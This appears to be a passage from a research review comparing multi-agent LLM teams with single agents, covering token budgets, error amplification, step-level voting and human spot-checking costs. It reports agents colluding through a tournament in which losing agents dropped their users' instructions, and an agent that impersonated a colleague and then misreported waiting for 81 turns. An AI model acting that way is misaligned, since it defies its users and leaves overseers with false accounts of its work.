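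The records of individual runs suggest why. A single agent working on a financial question searched the news, then company filings, and had to answer before it had covered enough. In a centralised team, one agent covered news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three actions in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place six blocks, and craft. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two added almost nothing, but their messages used up budget.

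The same dependence on task structure appears in distributed computing, the study of many computers working together. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that the field's classical laws also describe how teams of language models scale. Under the best known of these, Amdahl's law, if half of a job has to happen in sequence, four workers can finish it at most 1.6 times as fast as one, because they can share only the other half.

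### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues gave every system the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. The teams took many more turns than the single agent, so they had fewer tokens for each turn. The next table shows tokens per turn, calculated by dividing 4,800 by the average number of turns. The last column, error amplification, is explained below.

| Design | Success rate | Turns per task | Tokens per turn | Error amplification |
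|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 667 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 421 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 184 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 173 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 108 | 5.1 |

The number of turns also grew faster than team size, roughly in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power 1.7. Extending that trend to ten agents gives about 157 turns, or 30 tokens per turn. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too few tokens left for reasoning.

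But the total budgets were probably not equal. The study reports that a single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as a centralised team. Both solved about the same share of tasks, so the team must have used around three times as many tokens. The study matched only reasoning tokens, and only on average, without stopping runs at a fixed limit. With a strict limit on all tokens, the teams would probably have scored lower than the table shows.

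A budget of 4,800 tokens is also small. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested these results in customer-service conversations where single agents wrote between about 3,500 and 61,000 tokens on average, depending on the model and the type of customer. A team with a larger budget might recover some of the lost performance, since it could send the same messages and still have tokens left for the work.

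Toby Ord, a philosopher who also writes about AI progress, estimated that a group of four agents used about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 475*). That is about 100% extra computation at equal accuracy. Because the four run in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time, and Ord thinks speed is the main reason to use them. Larger groups are less efficient, since ten times as many agents achieve only what one agent would with three to five times as many tokens.

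### What "17 times" measures

In the study, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog (Kim and Liu, 2026), describes this measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. The 17.2 figure does not necessarily mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes as one agent.

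The paper's own definition is different. Trace-level error amplification estimates how much extra computational work comes from failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the records of each run. Task-level error amplification, which is closer to the everyday meaning, divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

**task-level error amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)**

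The independent team failed about 18% more often than one agent (63.0 / 53.4 ≈ 1.18). The centralised team failed almost exactly as often as one agent (53.7 / 53.4 ≈ 1.01).

The ranking of the designs still makes sense, because an orchestrator that reads every result before combining them can notice when two agents contradict each other or when one has ignored a fact established earlier. Errors from ignoring established facts occurred at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% in single agents, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised teams. More communication can also cause errors. Misunderstood messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures occurred at a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid team and 1.8% in the centralised team.

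It is less clear how much error amplification itself explains. After accounting for the other differences between designs, Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of amplification by itself on success. The analysis also has only five amplification values, because each design has a single value for all six benchmarks. They did find that the effect of amplification depended on the single agent's score, with more harm on tasks that one agent already did well.

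Centralised teams did better than independent ones, which is still encouraging for anyone who wants to check the work, since an orchestrator is a natural place to put a check. On average, the centralised team was almost as accurate as one agent, though it took nearly four times as many turns. The independent team did worse partly because its final step never compared the agents' answers, unlike systems in which several agents vote on each step.

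### What messages leave out

The strongest evidence that messages lose information comes from an old experiment on human groups. In it, researchers give every member the same facts, which point to the wrong decision, and give one or a few members private facts that point to the right one. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so the private facts have too little influence.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) applies this test to groups of four AI agents. Azhar and Warren's *Why one AI is better than four* (2026) reports that most families of models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs after a discussion, while a single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. The gap comes entirely from dividing the information, since nothing else about the decision changed. The test deliberately gives the decisive facts to only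 a few agents, so the gap would be smaller on a task where each agent's facts pointed to the right choice.

Tran and Kiela, whose comparison on thinking tokens appeared earlier, make a theoretical argument for the same conclusion. An agent's message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it was written from, so a single agent that uses its context perfectly does at least as well as any team with the same budget. In their experiments, one agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Real models don't use their contexts perfectly, so a team can do better when the context is long or cluttered.

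### Two agents in one codebase

Software is hard for teams because each member's work has to fit with everyone else's. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents built two features in the same codebase and could communicate while working. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent building both features. Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the main bottleneck is social intelligence rather than coding skill.

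This loss is larger than in Kim and colleagues' software repair tests, where centralised teams did only 3% worse than one agent. One likely reason is that those teams had an orchestrator that could reconcile the agents' work, whereas the two agents in *CooperBench* had to agree between themselves. The models are no longer the best available, but later ones seem to have the same problem, since the coding agents described in the previous section often overwrote each other's files.

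Mert Cemri and colleagues had studied such failures in 2025, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They read records of teams at work and sorted what went wrong into 14 types, in three groups:

- Faults in specification include an agent that ignores its assigned role or repeats steps that it has already finished.
- Misalignment between agents includes withholding information that another agent needs, or ignoring what another agent said.
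- Faults in verification include stopping too early and checking the result only superficially.

People who labelled the same records agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But some of these faults, such as repeating finished steps, also occur in single agents. Finding out how many team failures come from dividing the work therefore requires comparing the team with one agent on the same tasks.

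#### Cognition against Anthropic

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published seemingly opposite advice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described a request to clone *Flappy Bird*, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent may build scenery in the style of *Super Mario* while another builds a bird that neither matches it nor moves as it should. The two subagents don't see each other's choices about style. Passing on the original request doesn't solve this, because the choices come up during the work. Cognition recommended a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a model that compresses the history when it grows too long.

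In the same month, Anthropic described how it built its research system, the team of agents mentioned earlier that beat a single agent but used far more tokens. Its engineers found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a web-browsing test. That suggests much of the team's advantage came from using more tokens. Having multiple agents let the system use more tokens than one context could hold.

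The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Anthropic warned that teams suit tasks poorly when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and gave most coding as an example. It had also seen research divided badly when the lead agent's instructions were vague. In a project on the shortage of computer chips, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Cognition was writing mainly about agents that build things, where the pieces have to match. Searching is easier to divide because subagents that read different pages can't break each other's work.

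Neither company had compared a team with a single agent on the same budget, so the posts are evidence of the problems their engineers ran into, not of how much performance is lost by splitting the work. Anthropic's experiment with private facts, a year later, gives a clearer idea of the size of that loss. The single agent did better, even though the experiment involved no code.

### Where the 45% threshold comes from

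Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents stops paying off once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, an equation that predicts a system's success rate from properties such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. In that equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to:

**0.040 − 0.236 × *P***

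Here *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Adding agents has no predicted effect when *P* is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which is a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents lower the predicted score.

The threshold is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if 0.236 is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 0.236 is also uncertain. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, and that term was no longer significant when Kim and colleagues corrected for this. After the correction, the single agent's score remained a significant predictor of every system's score. This shows that teams do well where one agent does well, which would be true even if the benefit of a team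 never declined.

The full equation has a modest fit, explaining about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations not used to fit it. Kim and Liu reported 51% for an earlier version with 180 configurations. An equation containing only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full equation does better at ranking the designs, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for an equation based on model ability alone. However, those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues found it much harder to predict success rates on a benchmark not used in the fitting. The journal version describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

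#### Testing the rule on new tasks

Kim and colleagues tested the threshold on 16 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and it correctly predicted whether a team would beat one agent in 15 of them. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so the margin of error was about 20 points. The team's score was also the best of the four designs, and the best of four noisy scores will often beat a single agent's by luck. Yang and Shi simulated a test this small and found that it would reach 15 out of 16 only 4% of the time if the benefit of teams really declined as the single agent's score rose, compared with 1% if there were no decline. The result favours the rule but overstates its reliability.

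Yang and Shi then tested the rule on 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In their team, an orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the company's database, and a third advised on company policy. The three agents shared one budget, about four times what a single agent typically wrote in a conversation.

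The team did worse than one agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the researchers' technical checks, and tied in the other. The rule correctly predicted all ten losses above the 45% threshold, but so would a rule that one agent always wins. Only two combinations were clearly below the threshold, where the rule predicts that the team will do better, and the team lost those by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the budget limit, one of these two teams matched the single agent by using 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still lost by 10 points.

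Most of the losses came from running out of budget, which happened in 666 of the team's 1,950 conversations. The team made 43 wrong changes to the database and the single agent made 55, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, although the team was supposed to be better at preventing them.

The design had a serious flaw. The orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the tools that the database agent used, so the two agents acted on different pictures of the situation. Of the orchestrator's 2,744 orders to change the database, 13% named a tool that didn't exist, and only 25% went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, where 13 of 18 orders went through, but did not repeat the main experiment. The team's losses therefore overstate the cost of a well-designed division.

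Yang and Shi also tested one agent that planned each step and reviewed the plan in a single context, with the same budget limit as the team. This helps separate the effect of dividing work among agents from the effect of extra planning. In one of the two combinations below the threshold, this agent succeeded in 36% of conversations, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team, although it used nearly as many tokens as the team. In the other, the rates were 27%, 33% and 19%, respectively. Planning and reviewing in one context did little harm, and dividing them among agents did more, though the planning agent could see tool definitions that the team's orchestrator lacked.

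### Whether stronger models lose more

If the benefit of a team declines as one agent gets better, splitting work will hurt performance more with each generation of models. Part of this is arithmetic, because a team can add at most 10 points to an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but can lose up to 90. The two largest losses Yang and Shi reported, 71 and 81 points, both occurred where the single agent succeeded in more than 90% of conversations.

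Measuring the trend properly is difficult, because the gain from a team is the team's score minus the single agent's. Suppose the two are equally good and each solves 45% of a large set of tasks. In a test of only 20 tasks, luck will often move the single agent's score by 11 points. When it is lucky, the team appears to lose, and when it is unlucky, the team appears to gain, so the gains seem to shrink as the single agent improves even though nothing has changed. Yang and Shi prove that the slope measured this way tends towards:

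**λβ − (1 − λ)**

Here β is the true slope, and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. If λ is 0.8 and β is zero, the measured slope is still −0.2. To avoid this bias, they estimated each model's ability from its scores with the other two companies' customers. Their corrected slope was −0.41, which would mean the team loses another 4 points for every 10 points of ability. But the confidence interval runs from −1.51 to +0.68, so the experiment doesn't show whether stronger models lose more.

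#### Small models that splitting rescues

Studies that test a wider range of models show a clearer pattern. In the recent test of factual questions described earlier, separate calls helped the weaker models and hurt the strongest. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) covers an even wider range, from a model with about half a billion parameters that runs on a laptop to Claude Fable 5.1. The task was to turn plain-English requests into edits of a 3D scene, which requires working out which objects the user means, which operation to apply and what settings to use.

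A model doing the whole task had to produce all of this itself. In the split version, ordinary code worked out the objects and the operation from the wording of the request and passed them to the model as fixed inputs. The model supplied the settings and handled ambiguous cases. The table gives accuracy on 88 test items, and separately on the 22 that tested the choice of operation.

| Model | All items, whole | All items, split | Operation, whole | Operation, split |
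|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 27% | 85% | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 71% | 88% | 76% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 77% | 89% | 95% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 89% | 95% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 90% | 100% | 86% |

The smallest model gained 58 points and the strongest gained 1. The small model had failed mostly because the program couldn't read its output. This happened on 51 of the 88 items when the model did the whole task, and on none when the code had already determined the objects and the operation. Splitting the task also cut the small model's average output from 1,385 tokens to 26.

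These results agree with the direction of Kim and colleagues' rule but not with its 45% threshold. Models that scored between 71% and 81% on the whole task, far above that threshold, still gained 8 to 17 points from splitting. This is probably because the removed pieces went to program code instead of to other agents. Code doesn't use up the model's budget or need an account of another agent's reasoning. The 45% rule concerns the overhead of coordinating agents, so it should not be applied to every way of dividing a task.

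This kind of split can also lower accuracy, as the last two columns show. Once code chose the operation, every model scored 86% on that step, which helped weak models but hurt strong ones such as Fable, which had got all 22 right by itself. Fable's total still rose slightly because the code was much better than any model at identifying the objects, raising Fable's score on that step from 68% to 91%. The test is small, since Fable's 14-point drop is only three items, and the method works only where someone has already labelled the objects in the scene. Still, the result suggests that a division designed for one generation of models may need to be redone for the next.

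In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, small models with an orchestrator also outperformed much larger single models on tasks requiring many tools. The study didn't compare the team with a single small agent that had the team's total budget, so it can't show whether dividing the work helped. The orchestrator's ability mattered most in that study, while Kim and colleagues found that the other agents' ability mattered more, so the best place for a strong model in a team may depend on the task.

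#### Harder problems and better teammates

Strong models may also become better at working together. In Anthropic's test with private facts, Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models, though one agent with all the facts still did better. By contrast, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight earlier models in a setting where they lost nothing by helping a teammate, and found that a model's ability did not predict how well it cooperated. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result.

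Better cooperation between agents does not always serve their users. A LessWrong post on Anthropic's research describes several Mythos agents whose users had given them conflicting goals for the same codebase. The agents proposed a tournament to decide whose version performed best. The losers gave up their users' instructions and handed the codebase to the winner. Someone who checked only the finished code would see a working program and not know that the agents had set aside some users' instructions.

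Teams have recently done well on problems that one agent usually fails to solve. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a team that first explored different approaches and then checked each promising answer solved 78%. Agents working alone tended to stick to one line of reasoning. The comparison shows the value of good organisation, but the systems may have used different amounts of computation, so it doesn't show what one agent could do with the largest team's budget.

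*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that shared notes in a common folder with separate attempts by the same model. On ARC-AGI-3, a communicating team solved as many unfamiliar puzzles as a group of independent agents four times its size. Four communicating agents also wrote a program for recognising handwritten digits in 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best of four independent attempts. Agents in these tasks could see whether an idea improved the score, so they could use each other's discoveries immediately. The researchers warn that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

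These results suggest that a team's performance relative to a single agent depends less on how strong the model is than on how hard the task is for that model. When one agent can already do the work reliably, dividing it among several mostly adds messages and chances for error, and each new generation of models can do more tasks reliably. On problems at the edge of a model's ability, extra attempts and a second look at promising answers can help more than the added messages hurt. People also most want to check the answers to these problems, and the successful teams could check theirs, using either a score or a separate round of verification.

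## Checking and correcting every small step

A system that divides a task into small steps can check its work throughout, instead of waiting for a promising answer, and catch mistakes before later steps build on them.

### How errors add up

If a task has *s* steps and each has the same chance *p* of being right, regardless of what happened before, the chance that every step is right is *p*ˢ. At 99% per step, this is 90% for ten steps, 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Raising *p* to 99.9% increases the figure for 1,000 steps to 37%.

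Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because some mistakes do no lasting harm. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 36.9% of successful research runs. Mistakes also cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs of agents doing software, command-line and scientific work. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%.

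Catching the first mistake early could prevent many later ones, and there is usually time to do it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

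Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A check on the renaming would have been enough to stop the rest.

Late repairs often fail. On one group of tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the model MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one of its errors in 72% of the tasks where it made any, but finished only 7% of those tasks correctly.

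### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested how far correction at every step can go. They used Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that write out the whole solution in one response do well up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves), and then their success rate falls to zero.

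Their system, MAKER, uses a separate set of model calls for every move:

1. Each call receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting positions, which go to the next step.
2. The system discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It keeps collecting replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, and then makes that move.

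If a reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that the vote picks the right move is:

**1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)**

This is because swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and every wrong vote for a right one, turns any sequence that ends with the right answer *k* votes ahead into one that ends with the wrong answer *k* votes ahead. The swapped sequence is ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ times as likely as the original. At 99% accuracy, this factor is 1/99 for a lead of one vote, and each further vote divides it by 99. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

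| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run | Average replies per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

With a fourth reply per move, the task goes from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this accuracy a task ten times as long needs at most one more vote per step.

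#### Which model to use, and what it cost

Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves, then estimated the cost of a run with a 95% chance of having no errors.

| Model | Errors per move | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
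| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |

GPT-4.1 nano costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini, but it would have cost 12 times as much for the whole run because it needs many more votes. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because GPT-4.1 mini's provider was more reliable. With a required lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The projected cost of that run was $3,500, but the paper doesn't report the actual cost.

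Voting roughly tripled the number of calls compared with making one call per move. The total computation can't be meaningfully compared with that of one model writing out the whole solution, because no amount of computation gets that model to 20 disks. But a model with access to a programming tool could write a short program that solves the puzzle with very little computation. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and treat the puzzle as a test of whether models can carry out long procedures reliably.

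#### How small the pieces should be

They also calculated what happens when each call makes *m* moves instead of one. If *c* is the cost of generating one move, the whole task costs about:

**cost ≈ *c* × *s* × *k* / (*p*ᵐ⁻¹ × (2*p* − 1))**

Pieces quickly become too expensive as they get larger, because two replies count as the same vote only if they match on every move. At 99% accuracy, pieces of 100 moves would cost about twice as much as single moves, and pieces of 1,000 moves about 17,000 times as much.

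Single moves may not be the cheapest choice, though. Pieces of 30 moves need a lead of only three votes for a 95% chance of success, and by this formula they cost about the same as single moves. The formula leaves out the saving from reading the instructions once per piece instead of once per move, but it also assumes that models stay equally accurate as their replies get longer. The main benefit of the smallest pieces may be that each is easier to check.

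### Where voting fails

MAKER's success depends on four conditions. Someone must specify the steps in advance, and each call must receive everything it needs. The right answer must be the most likely one at every step, and errors must be independent across repeated replies. Towers of Hanoi meets all four conditions unusually well.

Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own summary of the work, describes MAKER as executing a known plan and leaves planning for later research. In a small extension, GPT-4.1 mini also had to divide the task itself, with voting on both the proposed divisions and the answers. This version multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. Both results were better than a single call's, but multiplication has a standard procedure that the model already knows.

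In less orderly work, the plan itself is often wrong. In 56 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, a plan or policy was at fault. Returning the agent to an earlier state would only have led it to repeat the mistake, and voting on how to carry out each step would not have fixed a bad plan.

#### One hard step is enough

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied the same kind of voting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which *n* red and *n* blue pieces must swap sides on a row of cells with one empty space. The prompt contained the best strategy, and the solution takes only (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 pieces of each colour. The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the puzzle. In the last column, the model sometimes predicts several moves ahead, as described below.

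| Model and pieces per colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

Voting failed in a run of a few hundred moves, although it had succeeded in a run of a million in the other puzzle. The models were almost always right on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time, usually because they lost or added a piece when copying out a long row of the same colour. Voting on those difficult moves makes the result worse. If *p* is 40%, the formula gives the right move a 23% chance of winning with a lead of three votes, and less than 2% with a lead of ten. A single such move ruins the run, however accurate the model is on the rest.

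The hard moves differed from model to model, and GPT-5.2 did better with 16 pieces than with 15. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether voting will work, and a developer needs to know its accuracy on the hardest step.

These failures also show that a complete description of the current state may not be enough for a model to find the next step reliably. The position of the pieces is all a player needs to find the next move, but on GPT-5.2's hardest move with 15 pieces, it was right only half the time when it started from the position just before that move. It was right every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward.

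Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, uses this effect. It first samples several independent predictions of the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes among these predictions for the move in question. For o4-mini with 13 pieces, this took about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting and 460,000 for one call per move. The model recovered its accuracy by working on more of the task at a time, which makes the pieces to check larger.

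### Agreement is not an independent check

In Pushkin and Abbé's hardest tests, the model's first predictions were often unanimous and wrong, so the system accepted them without further checking. Copies of one model have the same training and receive the same prompt, so they can make the same mistake.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how common this is. They collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on whether factual claims had support, mathematical solutions were correct, programs worked and answers were true. They then estimated the correlation between the errors of each pair of voters, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always fall on the same cases. For repeated votes from one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes barely reduced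 errors. The correlation between models from different families averaged about 0.6.

Correlated errors put a limit on what voting can achieve. If each voter is right with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then even an infinite number of voters is wrong with probability:

**Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)**

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.6, the limit is about 14%. A single voter is wrong 20% of the time, so adding any number of different models would remove less than a third of the errors.

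Other studies found the same problem with different kinds of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

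Voting among copies of a model can even make step checking less accurate. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) covers models that judge the steps of mathematical solutions. On one measure that used altered solutions, majority voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy from 76% to 32% because the model consistently applied the wrong rule. Voting was more useful after further training in how to judge steps.

These results differ from MAKER's because the models were making different kinds of errors. In Towers of Hanoi, GPT-4.1 mini's errors were mostly random slips. Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on the same 10,000 moves, and no move was wrong both times. At an error rate of 0.22%, each run would contain about 22 errors. The two runs would have shared all 22 if the model always failed on the same moves, and almost certainly none if the errors were independent. Developers can use this test on any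 task where they have the right answers for a sample of steps, but a sample of 10,000 will probably miss a hard step that occurs once in a million.

MAKER met at least one such step, move 10,241, which took 18 votes. In two of the wrong replies the paper shows, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and so made the same illegal move. It wrote the resulting positions differently, though, so the system counted the replies as separate answers, which split the votes for the wrong move.

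A simple program could have rejected both replies immediately, because each left a larger disk on top of a smaller one. Such a program is a true local check because it compares a step with the puzzle's rules instead of another copy's answer. MAKER's filter checked only the format and that all 20 disks were present. When a step can be checked against rules, a test or a source document, doing so is usually more useful than adding votes. Discarding long or badly formatted replies is a cruder check. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 once a reply passed 700 tokens, and the filter reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

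### Voting on more realistic tasks

Outside puzzles, the best test of voting at every step comes from agents that use websites. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had agents running the open model gpt-oss-120b sample several possible actions at each step, such as clicking a button or typing into a form, and carry out the most common one.

| Actions sampled per step | Simulated websites: success | Tokens per task | Live websites: success | Tokens per task |
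|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On simulated websites, using about ten times the tokens raised success by four points, and doubling the tokens again brought no further gain. On live websites, where tasks took 17 steps on average, voting lowered success by a third. Lee and colleagues think votes for the right action were probably split between different wordings of it. Having the model read the candidate actions along with the page and choose one worked better. With five candidates and ten such readings per step, success on live websites rose to 30.7%, using about 12 times the tokens of a single action. The live results come from one run, and another model judged the outcomes.

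Web tasks don't meet most of MAKER's conditions. Nobody specifies the steps in advance, several actions may be acceptable, and the page may not show everything that matters. Business paperwork should suit voting better. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for the agent company Lyzr, apply voting across different models to financial documents, customer-support routing and contracts. They report a reliability 14,700 times that of a single agent. Each step must be small and checkable and have a single right answer, which is a sensible test for any developer to use. But they assume that errors are independent. If so, a majority of five voters that are each wrong 5% of the time would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Li and Hai's measurements suggest a much smaller gain for steps that require judgement.

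This method works best on long, repetitive tasks that follow a fixed procedure and on which the model's errors are slips, such as copying figures from thousands of forms into a standard table. Ordinary code handles many of these tasks even better. Voting is most useful when each step has one right answer but requires reading ordinary language, which code does badly.

Voting doesn't always require splitting the task. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), agents answered whole questions about office documents up to four times, and the most common answer was right more often than a single attempt, especially for the weaker agents. When a task has a short answer, voting on the final answer may be enough to remove random errors, though it doesn't show a checker where an error occurred.

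### How much a person would have to read

Checking a million-move Towers of Hanoi solution by hand is impractical, even though each move is easy to check. Published measurements of how long people take to check an agent's steps are hard to find. If each move took ten seconds, checking the whole solution would take about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. At $20 an hour, that would cost $58,000, about 17 times the projected cost of the computation. Wang and colleagues excluded seven records longer than 200,000 characters from their study because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass".

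A checker can instead read a random sample of steps. If one step in *N* is bad and the checker reads *n* of them, the chance of catching it is:

**n / N**

If only one move in the 20-disk solution were bad, reading 1,000 moves would take nearly three hours and give about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to read 95% of the moves. If *b* of the *N* moves are bad, the chance of finding at least one by reading *n* moves is about 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵇ, which rises quickly as *b* grows. If 1% of the moves were bad, reading 300 would take 50 minutes and give a 95% chance of finding one.

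Spot checks can therefore estimate how often a system makes mistakes, but they are unlikely to catch a rare one. A checker who reads *n* steps and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that errors occur less than once in a million steps, the checker would need to read three million steps without finding an error, nearly three times as many as the puzzle has. Random samples can't provide enough assurance for a task where one bad step ruins the result. They are much more useful when a few errors are tolerable, as with a large set of separate forms.

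The checker can do better by choosing which steps to read. Steps on which the copies disagree are more likely to be hard, and Lee and colleagues found more disagreement in runs that failed. At GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, about 6,900 of the million moves would have at least one wrong vote among the first three, and a person could read those in about 19 hours. Reading only those would miss any step where every copy made the same mistake, so the checker would still need to read a random sample of the unanimous steps. All of these figures assume that the checker recognises a bad step on sight, and that a step that looks right alone also fits with the others.

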